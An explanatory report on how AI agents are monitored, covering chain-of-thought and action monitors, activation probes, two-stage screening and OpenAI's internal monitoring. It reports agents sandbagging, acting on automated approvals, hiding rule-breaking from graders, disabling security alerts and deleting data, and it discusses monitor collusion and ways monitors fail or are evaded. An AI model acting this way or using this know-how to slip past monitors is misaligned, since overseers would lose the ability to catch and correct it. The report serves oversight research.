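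A perfect monitor scores 1, a coin toss scores 0.25, and a monitor that flags everything scores 0. But the formula gives both kinds of error equal weight, which is a problem when harm is rare. A monitor with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate scores 0.81. If only ten of 10 million runs a month are harmful, that monitor raises about a million false alarms a month. Reducing the false positive rate to 0.1% would remove 99% of those alarms but raise the score only to 0.90. The score is therefore a good guide to how much evidence a record contains, but a poor guide to whether a company could practically run the monitor on all its traffic.

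On average across the suite, monitors that could read the chain of thought, with or without the actions, did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions. Monitors' scores also generally rose as the models reasoned for longer. Guan and colleagues had reported both patterns for earlier models. An operator may therefore be able to make a model somewhat easier to monitor by setting it to reason for longer, though this uses more tokens and slows the work.

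The chain of thought helps most when harmless and harmful behaviour differ only in intent. According to OpenAI, many highly destructive actions are incriminating enough for an actions-only monitor to flag. But if a model does poor safety research, a monitor can't tell from its actions alone whether the model lacked the skill or was sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Astra difficult cybersecurity problems in a simulation. Astra often (81%) tried to ask the user for permission before certain actions, but sometimes (27%) it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of these cases, Astra recognized in its raw chain of thought that the messages were automated. A log of actions would show a request, a reply and then the action, so Astra would appear to have believed it had permission.

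*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) also reports that access to reasoning improved detection when an agent revealed a hidden side task in its chain of thought but left no sign of it in its tool calls. However, the paper's main monitors read only actions, so that they still work when the chain of thought is missing or misleading.

A monitor that reads only the chain of thought can miss relevant information elsewhere in the transcript. In a test of whether a model obtained consent before acting, the monitor disagreed with the grader in some cases because the user gave approval in a later message that the monitor could not see. Candid reasoning can also cause false alarms. On a set of impossible coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes wrote about shortcuts that it tried and then reversed, and the monitor mistook these honest runs for cheating.

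The ranking of the monitors changed when OpenAI instructed the models to secretly carry out a sabotage task alongside real coding work. Monitors that saw the actions detected significantly more sabotage than the one that read only the chain of thought. A monitor that read everything, and that OpenAI had tuned for recall with little concern for false alarms, missed almost nothing. Reasoning seems to be more informative when a model has no motive to conceal anything, but actions are harder to disguise, so an overseer who doesn't know whether a model has such a motive needs both.

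### When the transcript gets long

More material helps only if the monitor can use it, and monitors vary so widely in ability that the choice of monitor can matter as much as the choice of records. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) compared models that cost less than $10 per million output tokens, which a company might consider using to screen a lot of traffic at that price. The worst missed about 70% of misbehaviour, and the best missed less than 10%. GPT-oss-120b and Grok-4-Fast were among the models that rarely raised false alarms, while two of Meta's Llama 3.1 models flagged a lot of harmless behaviour.

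The benchmark included only open-source models with context windows of at least 32,768 tokens. A model at that minimum could fit just over a quarter of the billing run's 120,000-token transcript. Models with large enough windows can read the whole transcript but may still miss the one relevant passage.

*The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested this by placing the relevant fact in the middle of an agent's session and varying the session's length from 2 to 64 turns. On average, the seven monitors got steadily worse as sessions grew longer, but no individual monitor followed that pattern. Some still performed well on long sessions, while two that were near-perfect on short sessions did barely better than chance on long ones, a drop that their short-session results didn't predict. An overseer therefore has to test a monitor on runs as long as the ones it will screen. The billing agent calls its model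 60 times in forty minutes, so an agent working all day at that rate would far exceed the range of this experiment.

In another condition, no single transcript contained anything that could distinguish the two cases the monitor had to tell apart. Accuracy stayed between 49.6% and 50.3% at every transcript length. A monitor does no better with sixty turns of text than with two if the record omits the distinguishing fact, and a trace that omits content by default can leave an overseer without that fact.

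If long transcripts confuse some monitors, showing them only an extract, such as the last few steps, might help. But an extract can leave out information the monitor needs. In a 150-step run, a five-step extract would usually omit the engineer's original instructions, and without those instructions a monitor can't tell whether the agent has exceeded them.

A monitor that works during a run is also limited to what has happened so far. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) measured whether monitors recognize a violation in time. Its dataset consists of coding agents' runs averaging 12.7 steps, and each harmful run is labeled with the step where the violation began. The early intervention rate is the share of detected harmful runs in which the first alarm comes at the violation or within three steps after it. A filter with 847 fixed patterns flagged 86% of harmful runs, but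 its early intervention rate was 23%, about the same as the 24% expected from alarms at random moments. More than three quarters of its alarms were triggered by harmless code, before the agent had done anything wrong. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all harmful runs that it caught in time, about 20%. A detector that judged the meaning of each step had an early intervention rate of 89%. These rates may not carry over to agents at work, because older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3, generated the runs from descriptions of security incidents, and the text was cleaner than real logs.

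Summaries are a compromise between an extract and the whole transcript. *Stress Testing Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Against Covert Misalignment* (2026) describes a monitor that reads a run in pieces of fixed size. After each piece, it updates a running summary and scores how suspicious the agent's behaviour has been so far. With pieces of 10,000 tokens, it would read the billing run in twelve pieces. This method has the same weakness as hierarchical reporting. If the monitor leaves a detail from the second piece out of the summary because it looks harmless, it can't connect that detail with something in the ninth.

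### How far to trust written reasoning

The chain of thought has an unusual combination of advantages among the records that a run produces. People and ordinary language models can read it because it is text, and the agent writes it before acting, so a fast monitor has a chance to step in. Korbak and colleagues add that it can expose problems before they cause harm. For instance, when models pretend to have goals that people would approve of, their reasoning often reflects the pretence.

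How long these advantages will last depends on why models reason in writing. Korbak and colleagues distinguish necessity, where a model cannot solve a hard problem without writing out intermediate steps, from propensity, where training has led it to tend to reason aloud. A propensity could fade from one model to the next, but a model that needed written reasoning to plan something complicated would have to leave a record of the plan. Korbak and colleagues consider it unclear how much of the observed benefit comes from each.

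Davies and Bearman break the argument for reading the chain of thought into five conditions. The model must need written reasoning to do complex work, people must be able to read that reasoning, and it must reflect the computation the model performed. A monitor must then be able to detect harmful behaviour from the reasoning, and do so better than it could from actions alone. If an early condition fails, the later ones no longer matter.

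Readability is the easiest of these to check. Some models' reasoning has drifted away from standard English and uses words in ways that human readers find unnatural. In a report on misaligned agents, OpenAI printed plain-language interpretations beside excerpts from the agents' chains of thought, presumably because the originals were hard to follow. Davies and Bearman recommend that companies report a readability score from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow), assigned by a language model whose ratings researchers have calibrated against people's.

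Even fluent reasoning can be unfaithful, misrepresenting how the model reached its answer. The model may settle on an answer at once and then compose plausible reasons for it. To detect this, researchers plant a cue that demonstrably changes the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it. The model may also need the extra computation that comes with writing more tokens, although the words do not describe that computation. To test for this, researchers alter or remove parts of the text and see whether performance falls, as it should if the model relies on what the text says. Finally, the wording may carry information that an ordinary reader can't see. If so, a paraphrase with the same apparent meaning should make the model perform worse.

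No single test covers all these faults, so Davies and Bearman ask companies to report results from a set of tests, run before and after the later stages of training. They found no leading developer that does so in full. Anthropic and OpenAI each publish some faithfulness results but measure faithfulness differently, and Google DeepMind does not report such results systematically in its safety reports.

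An unfaithful chain of thought can still be useful. If the billing agent writes that it will switch off a test, the overseer has reason to look at the test, even if the agent's stated motive is wrong. The greater danger is assuming the agent did nothing wrong when its chain of thought mentions nothing suspicious, because the chain of thought may be incomplete.

Training can make matters worse, since rewarding or penalizing what a model writes in its chain of thought can make the text less informative.

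### GPT-6 Astra and the decline in monitorability

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Monitorability has fallen in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, lists this decline among the seven most important facts about the launch's safety.

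A monitor that reads only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol for most lengths of reasoning. Most of the overall gap arose because Astra's chains of thought are shorter, more often empty or nearly empty, and more likely to omit the evidence that the monitor needs. On several tests, the gap largely disappeared when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length.

On two tests it did not. One of them added a patient's opinion to prompts containing health questions. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave what looked like an independent medical rationale, so the monitor had little chance of spotting the influence. Astra's wording also played a part on the impossible coding tasks, where it tended to describe a workaround as ordinary code organization, while GPT-5.6 Sol more explicitly called it a way around the rules. OpenAI does not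 take this as proof of deliberate concealment.

Monitors got more information from Astra's actions than from those of GPT-5.6 Sol, but less from its written reasoning. Part of the gain from actions is real, since on some tests Astra's final answers more often acknowledged the hint that had influenced them. But the gain overstates the improvement, because in one test both models leaked the same confidential figures and Astra scored better for hiding them less skilfully. The gain also didn't make up for the loss in written reasoning, as monitors with the full context still did worse on Astra at most output lengths.

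When OpenAI prevented Astra from reasoning in writing, the model could do far more than earlier models under the same restriction. The UK AI Security Institute's tests suggest that models may now manage tasks about ten times longer this way, measured by how long the tasks take a person. In Korbak and colleagues' terms, necessity therefore offers less protection than it used to, because models have less need to write out their reasoning. OpenAI has no current plans to offer customers a setting without reasoning, but a model that can do without written reasoning may also leave it out unprompted.

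Astra also has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought. OpenAI measured this by giving models problems along with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as to use only lowercase letters. For chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%, and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. A model would probably need this kind of control to mislead its overseers, but having it does not show that the model does so. When OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded, even against the company's internal monitors.

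OpenAI released Astra anyway, mainly on the grounds that it behaves better. In a simulation built from 54,218 internal coding tasks, the company's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for serious misbehaviour and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The comparison is partly circular, because a model that leaves less evidence will also be flagged less often. This matters less for the misbehaviour in question, which includes deleting data without approval and switching off monitoring systems, because it shows up in the model's actions, and Astra's actions are, if anything, easier to read. Few flags would be much less reassuring for subtler faults, such as deliberately weak research.

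Other companies report similar difficulties. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind calls the monitorability of its Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging compared to past models", although it finds the reasoning legible and informative. Anthropic has raised concerns about its most powerful models. The companies use different tasks, settings and scores, so these statements can't show whose models are easiest to oversee.

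The cause of Astra's decline is uncertain. Davies and Bearman mention press reports, which OpenAI has not categorically confirmed, that the model's design allows more reasoning without written text. OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes in architecture do not explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. That control and the model's ability to work without written reasoning rose together during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for its attempts at tasks.

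OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, sets out the company's approach. Its main precaution concerns graders, the programs that score each of a model's attempts during training. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning.

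OpenAI accidentally let graders see chains of thought during some of the training of recent models. It investigated and concluded that the evidence did not show damage to monitorability, although it expects that enough pressure of this kind would cause damage. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research, an outside group, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

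OpenAI is fairly confident that graders put no significant direct pressure on Astra's chain of thought. If that is right, monitorability can fall even when a company keeps its graders away from the reasoning, and only new measurements of each model will reveal the drop. In November 2026, OpenAI said it evaluates monitorability both during training and before deployment.

Outsiders will soon be able to check part of this work. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research, an AI testing organization, is placing a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. The claims the team will assess include one that monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert OpenAI's safeguards. Access to raw chains of thought is important for such work. When Apollo tested Astra before its release, it had to use GPT-5.5 for comparison because it could not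 see GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning.

OpenAI has also said it will not accept a further decline beyond a certain limit, which the system card does not specify, unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It is trying to reverse the decline in future models and is studying alternatives that do not depend on what a model writes, including monitors that read activations.

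## Reading internal activations to screen all traffic cheaply

A probe can score a model's activations even when the model writes down none of its reasoning. It scores them while the model is running, so the server can discard the activations instead of storing hundreds of gigabytes for a run like the billing agent's. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have built probes that screen users' conversations with their models.

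### From activations to a score

The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. A score near 1 means the activations resemble those the model produced on harmful examples. The operator chooses a threshold, and the probe flags any text that scores above it.

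Designers also choose which layers to read. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes, which read one layer from the middle of the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes an Anthropic probe that reads every layer. The researchers found that it missed more attacks when it read fewer layers.

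To train a probe, researchers run the model over conversations they have labelled harmful or harmless, then adjust w and b until the scores match the labels. The model doesn't change. Each label covers a whole conversation, but the probe has to score the answer token by token as it appears. A harmful conversation may open with a harmless greeting, and ordinary training would teach the probe to give greetings high scores. Anthropic's training method therefore gives most weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores, so the probe can score the greeting low without penalty. The method also averages scores over 16 tokens, which keeps one odd token from raising an alarm.

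Probes take little extra computation because they reuse activations the model has already computed to write its answer. For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate monitor with 4 billion parameters, which is small for a language model, needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

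Storing activations for later would lose much of this advantage. When Anthropic's researchers trained their probes, moving activations out of the processors' fast memory was so slow that recomputing them was more efficient. An overseer who later wants to try a new probe can also recompute activations by running the model over old transcripts, if someone has kept the transcripts and that version of the model.

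### Anthropic's two-stage screening

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are meant to stop users from jailbreaking a model, or getting around its safeguards, to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic generates training examples from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what the model may and may not help with. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the original version cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but added 23.7% to computing costs and raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

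That version judged requests and answers separately, so it could miss harm visible only when the two were read together. Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with an exchange classifier, which reads both, and then looked for ways to run it with less compute.

| System | Computing cost (original design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attack attempts | Share of real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
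| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier on all traffic | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier on all traffic, larger one on what it flags | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe on all traffic, larger classifier on what it flags | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

In the final system, the probe scores every exchange while the model writes its answer. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, scores the exchange too. The system then bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier. Combining them works better than using either alone because they tend to make different mistakes.

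Anthropic tried the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. At those rates, 10 million queries would lead to 550,000 escalations and 5,000 refusals. That is too many escalations for people to review, but a second classifier can review them, so the probe can raise more false alarms than would be tolerable if each one blocked a user.

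Anthropic says the new system adds roughly 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. The paper gives only relative figures for computation, but these are consistent with that estimate, since 3.5% of 23.7% is 0.8%. The improvement in refusals is less clear. The refusal rate was 0.38% for the published original and 0.05% for the new system, but it was only 0.073% for Anthropic's rebuilt version of the original design, and two intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

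Anthropic tested the defences by offering outsiders up to $35,000 for jailbreaks. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts against the final system and found one serious weakness, defined as an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight test questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. No attack got it to answer all eight. At the original design's rate, that many attempts would have found 3.7 serious weaknesses on average. At the previous version's rate, they would have found only 1.7, so finding one is weak evidence that the probe made the system harder to beat.

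The result also depends on who tested the system. The bounty hunters also found no attack that got all eight questions answered on the previous version, but experts outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools. These tests also don't measure the system's recall on ordinary traffic, because nobody knows how many harmful exchanges that traffic contained.

### What two stages save and what they miss

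The cost of two-stage screening follows a simple formula:

total cost = first stage + share escalated × second stage

Suppose the first stage adds 0.5% to the cost of running the model and escalates 2% of traffic to the second stage, which would add 25% if it read everything. Together they add 0.5% + 0.02 × 25% = 1% to the cost.

Anthropic's figures fit the formula. In the version without a probe, the small classifier used about a third as much compute as the larger one and escalated about 10% of traffic. If running the larger classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, and the small classifier accounts for 77% of it, as Cunningham and colleagues report. A probe that uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5% of traffic reduces the total to 0.055 units, about an eighth as much, which also matches the paper. Most of the saving comes from using less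 compute in the first stage, not from escalating less traffic.

The formula leaves out missed harm. The larger classifier never receives an exchange that the probe passes, so recall for the whole system is:

overall recall = first-stage recall × second-stage recall on what it receives

If the probe catches 80% of harmful exchanges and the classifier recognizes 95% of those, the system catches 76%. Even a perfect classifier could raise this only to 80%. Lowering the probe's threshold catches more harmful exchanges, but in the example each extra percentage point of traffic escalated adds a quarter of a percentage point to the overhead. The increase is small when little ordinary traffic looks suspicious. A computer security firm, whose legitimate work resembles an attack, might have to escalate 40% of its traffic, for a total overhead of 10.5%.

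Sending the larger classifier a random 0.1% of the traffic the probe passed would add only 0.025 percentage points to the overhead, but it would reveal little beyond the probe's common misses.

### Where Google DeepMind's probes fail

Kramár and colleagues studied probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on user-facing versions of Gemini. They compared their chosen design with a simple linear probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, instructed to classify the same prompts, which cost more than 10,000 times as much.

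| Error | Chosen probe | Simple linear probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses a short attack | 8.6% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Misses an attack in a very long prompt | 3.0% | 99.1% | 6.1% |
| Misses an attack that builds over several turns | 26.3% | 63.3% | 13.5% |
| Misses an attack that an AI model has reworded | 42.5% | 47.6% | 20.7% |
| Flags an ordinary coding prompt | 0.7% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
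| Flags a harmless security question | 6.7% | 11.4% | 14.1% |

The simple probe failed on long prompts because it averages its scores over every token. Some prompts ran to nearly a million tokens, mostly harmless code, so a short malicious request barely changed the average. The chosen probe averages over ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest result. Researchers could also have trained a probe directly on long prompts, but that would have taken 22 times the resources. An agent's transcript is also long and mostly harmless, so a probe that works on short chats may be useless on it.

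Some of the misses result from how DeepMind set the thresholds. It counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack because real attacks are very rare. Even so, the chosen probe would flag 70,000 of 10 million ordinary coding prompts.

DeepMind's two-stage version differs from Anthropic's. It accepts the probe's classification when the score is very high or very low and sends only the uncertain prompts, about 8%, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This had a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. No second model checks the prompts with very high or very low scores, so false alarms and misses among them go uncorrected. The probes also read only prompts, so they can't catch an agent that receives an innocent request and then does something harmful.

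### From dangerous users to misbehaving agents

Both companies built these systems to catch misuse by users, where the dangerous subjects are known in advance and a company can write rules about them. Constitutional classifiers would miss a billing agent that deletes the check for double charges, because the agent never mentions a dangerous subject such as weapons. To detect that kind of fault, a company needs labelled examples of agents misbehaving, and real ones are scarce.

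Early results for such probes are mixed. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes for sabotage and deception outperformed every text monitor that read only a model's actions, at a fraction of the cost and without relying on the chain of thought. But these probes can be only as accurate as the model's beliefs. If the billing agent wrongly concludes that the check is outdated, there is no deception to detect. The paper also warns that false positives could be a problem in practice.

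*AgentDecept* (2026) shows how large that problem can be. Its probe for falsified work had an AUROC of 0.979, so it would score a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one about 98% of the time. With the threshold set to flag 2% of harmless turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification. At 1%, it caught 18.9%. Even at 1%, if each of the billing run's 60 model calls counts as a turn and the errors are independent, 45% of harmless runs of that length would raise at least one false alarm.

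The *AgentDecept* probe read activations from GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed transcripts that Google's Gemini had produced. A customer that can't see its supplier's activations, such as the billing company, could do the same with an open model. But it would have to pay to run that model, so the probe would no longer be nearly free.

Probes can also fail when an agent is under attack. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026) trained probes on normal tool use and tested them on agents facing hostile instructions. For one model under one type of attack, three simple measures of the model's uncertainty each identified wrong actions better than the probe. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (2026) found that trained text monitors matched probes on data like their training data, and that a plain rule about permitted tools caught an unsafe call as soon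 as the call was visible. The probes' advantage was that they gave some warning before the call. That could matter for an irreversible action, although a gateway that checks each call before executing it can block any call its rules cover.

### Turning activations into text

A probe tests for one property that its designers chose beforehand. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a way to read activations without choosing a property in advance. One copy of the model turns an activation into a short written explanation, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from that text. Training rewards explanations that allow accurate reconstruction.

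These explanations can contain information that the transcript lacks. In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview broke a rule and then labelled its work as compliant. The explanations described the label as an attempt to mislead a grader, but nothing in the model's written output did. In a separate test, an AI auditor tried to find a hidden motivation that researchers had trained into a model. It succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the explanations and in less than 3% without them.

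The explanations are often wrong. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found that the explanations made false claims about the input text at a "substantial rate", which stayed about the same throughout training. Themes were more reliable than details, as were claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens. An overseer can check claims about the input against the transcript, but can't check claims about the model's internal reasoning this way. Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a correct explanation either. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a version, built on a small open model, that started from implausible explanations. It reconstructed activations nearly as well as the normal versions, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

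Explaining activations in text takes too much computation to screen all traffic. Each explanation is about 500 tokens long, so explaining one activation for each of the billing run's 120,000 tokens would produce 60 million tokens of text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain every token in a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. To look for signs that a model had recognized a test, they explained 50 random tokens per transcript. This flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both of which turned out to be about designing tests. In one experiment, however, the method found fewer signs than the model's written reasoning contained, apparently because the relevant passage was short and the random tokens missed it. Investigators can use the explanations to form hypotheses about a run that something else has flagged.

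### Matching monitoring to risk

Two-stage screening uses a first check of each exchange to determine how closely to examine it. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, propose that companies also set the level of monitoring in advance, based on the risk of each deployment. An agent that runs compliance checks on loan applications would get heavy monitoring, and one that summarizes meeting notes would get much less. Companies would also log selected details instead of every reasoning step and tool call. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that engineering budgets, rather than risk, currently determine what companies monitor.

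Sampling has a precedent in network security, where companies with too much traffic used protocols such as NetFlow to record perhaps 1 in every 1,000 packets (the small units in which data travels). Like any small random sample, these logs show large patterns, such as an attack that floods a server with a million packets, but miss most small events. If a stolen file travels in 100 packets, there is only about a 10% chance that the log contains even one of them. A single harmful step by an AI agent is also a small event, so sampling would probably miss it.

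Tiering also requires a company to know where the risk is. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that restricting agents cannot replace monitoring, because constraints "assume you can predict failures". Classifying deployments as low-risk requires the same prediction. They cite a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker instruct the assistant by email to leak a user's sensitive files. A company ranking agents by their tasks might well have put an office assistant near the bottom. They also mention an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive data for two hours in March 2026.

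Ranking agents by what they can access would be safer than ranking them by task. An assistant that reads messages from strangers and can open confidential files is dangerous even if its job is to summarize meetings. Access rights are also easier to determine than the chance of failure, since a company can list them before the agent starts work.

Some harmful runs will still fall outside the high-risk tier. Suppose six of a month's ten harmful runs occur in that tier, where a monitor with 90% recall examines every run, and the company reads 1 in 1,000 of all other runs. It would catch between five and six of the ten on average. If low-compute screening of the remaining traffic caught two of the other four, the total would rise to between seven and eight. Tiering is therefore a reasonable way to allocate compute-heavy checks and reviewers' time, as long as every deployment gets some screening.

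The case for logging less is weaker. Storing text is cheap, and the discarded details might be needed to explain a failure that nobody predicted, though Srikumar and Nguyen call the cost of retaining and processing everything impractical.

### What monitoring exposes

Privacy is a better reason to limit logs. In another of Srikumar and Nguyen's examples, a bank's agents verify new clients' identities and retrieve their credit histories. A full log of that work gives whoever runs the monitoring a second copy of the clients' files. Srikumar and Nguyen want the shared format for agent traces to specify from the start what a company logs, who can read the logs and how long the company keeps them.

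Activations can be just as revealing. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, explanations of activations can disclose a user's gender or occupation when the model can infer it from context, and they sometimes quote the input word for word. A probe exposes much less, because it produces only a score. In Anthropic's trial, about 94.5% of traffic went no further than the probe. But with different labels, a company could train a probe to look for signs of illness or political views instead of weapons.

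A report on groups of conversations may be enough for an overseer who wants to know about patterns. Anthropic built a system called Clio to produce such reports, so analysts can see what people use Claude for without opening anyone's conversation. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes its main steps. A model extracts a short description of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out personal details. Clio groups similar descriptions, discards groups that are too small (fewer than 50 conversations, for example) and summarizes the rest. A model then grades each summary for privacy from 1 to 5, with 1 for a summary that contains names or other direct identifiers.

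These protections can fail. *Clio* (2024) acknowledges that personal details might survive several stages, especially if the stages fail in the same cases. Suppose the extraction step and the final check each miss 1% of identifying details. If their errors are independent, 1 detail in 10,000 gets through both, but if they miss the same details, 1 in 100 does. The paper also warns that a summary could reveal something sensitive about a community without identifying any member, and Clio's developers audit the system regularly. *CLIOPATRA: Extracting Private Information from LLM Insights* treats leaks from such summaries as a practical threat.

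The minimum group size that protects individuals also hides rare events. If ten runs out of 10 million were harmful, Clio would either drop them because their group was too small or put them in a larger group of harmless runs. It could show a company that thousands of customers use agents to repair billing software, but not which agent deleted the check for double charges.

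## OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents

OpenAI had one of its most capable models read, in full, nearly every transcript from the coding agents that its own employees use. Anthropic and Google DeepMind instead screen traffic with probes, so that a larger model has to read only a small part of it. OpenAI described its system in March 2026, and it is still the fullest public example of near-total coverage.

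Internal agents warrant monitoring because of what they can access. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that AI companies use these agents for safety research and for training new models. A misaligned agent, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, could use that access to sabotage research that might expose it.

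### From transcript to reviewer

The monitor receives everything the agent saw and did, including its tool calls and chain of thought. If the billing agent that deleted the check for double charges worked at OpenAI, the monitor could compare the deletion with the engineer's request and the agent's written reasons. In March, the monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, set to its maximum reasoning effort.

The system grades the monitor's flags by severity, and the more severe cases reach human reviewers within 30 minutes. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which describes monitoring practices across AI labs, measures such delays from the end of the interaction. If the billing agent did something harmful in the fifth minute of its forty-minute run, a person might not learn of it until 65 minutes later.

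Grading is a second filter, because a harmful run that gets too low a grade receives no urgent human review. Grades can depend on guesses about motive. In one session, a model received hundreds of automated messages asking for the time and eventually replied with instructions to delete the sender's login keys. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attempt to manipulate the user, while some readers thought the model was trying to make the messages stop.

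### Five months of results

Over five months, the monitor examined tens of millions of runs, or 99.9% of OpenAI's internal coding traffic. It raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level. That is about one moderate alert per 10,000 runs if the total was 10 million, or one per 90,000 if it was 90 million. Moderate alerts averaged about seven a day, few enough for a small team to read closely.

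OpenAI's agents worked around restrictions, tried to upload files to the public internet and tried to manipulate users with hidden or hostile instructions. Most of this seemed to happen because the agents were too eager to finish the user's task. OpenAI reported no real case of sabotage, sandbagging or scheming (secretly pursuing aims that conflict with the developer's).

These figures count alerts, and the number of harmful runs could be much higher or lower. If every moderate alert was correct, there were about 1,100 such runs at 90% recall and 10,000 at 10% recall. The absence of alerts at the highest level is also weak evidence if the monitor's recall for the worst cases is low. If there were three such runs and the monitor had a 50% chance of catching each, it would miss all three one time in eight.

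The remaining 0.1% of traffic came mainly from custom or local setups that the monitor did not yet cover. If those runs went wrong as often as the rest, they would have contained about one moderate case in five months. But people who build an unusual setup may also give its agents unusual tasks or permissions, so the rate could be quite different.

OpenAI acknowledges in *How we measure alignment* that its monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take a long period of observation to detect. It adds that its researchers use agents in their own way, so the findings may not apply to other users.

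### The dispute over the monitor

Marcus Williams, who works on the monitoring at OpenAI, publicly answered critics after the March announcement. Several of them objected to using a monitor from the same model family as the agents it was watching, and asked why a scheming model would report itself.

Williams agreed that this was a concern and said that OpenAI needed to look for and measure collusion. He still favoured using mainly the most powerful models, partly because most of the misalignment found so far was an obsession with completing the task or seeming to complete it. He also said that several monitors, including older models, checked every run.

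His answer is convincing for the faults OpenAI had found. An agent that breaks a rule to finish its work is not colluding with its monitor, and a more capable monitor is more likely to understand what the agent did. The answer is weaker for a model with lasting aims of its own, because a closely related monitor might share them. Dawn Song, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, raises this objection to AI supervisors in general in Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents*. If a monitor protects its peer, she says, "the entire oversight architecture breaks." Older monitors reduce the risk only if they differ enough from the agent. A small model trained to imitate the agent's model could have inherited its faults.

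An agent can also weaken oversight without any such aims. OpenAI found one that had switched off security alerts because it misread a user's instruction not to send Slack messages. A monitor from the same model family would have no reason to hide this, but it might misread the instruction in the same way.

Other critics questioned OpenAI's evidence that the monitor worked. The monitor had flagged everything that employees reported independently, along with other cases, but employees may notice only obvious faults. One critic asked how it would perform against attacks designed to evade it. Williams replied that a model would first have to come up with such an attack. He expected the monitors to catch a model planning one, at least in the near term, because OpenAI's models seemed easy to monitor and unable to control their chains of thought. He called adversarial testing of the monitor a high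 priority.

That reply is less convincing now, because Astra, released six months later, had much more control over its written reasoning than earlier models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how much models can do without written reasoning and how well they control what they write. Models that are better at predicting text after their initial training can do more without written reasoning, and some changes in architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase control. Both measures are imperfect guides to monitorability, but the researchers conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

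GovAI also considers employee reports a weak test. A better one uses synthetic attacks, transcripts that researchers construct to contain the harmful actions a misaligned agent might take. Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag these, but GovAI points out that later filters can discard a flagged transcript before anyone reads it. If a monitor flags 90% of attacks, the filters pass on 80% of those, and reviewers recognise 90% of the attacks they see, people would act on only about 65% of the attacks.

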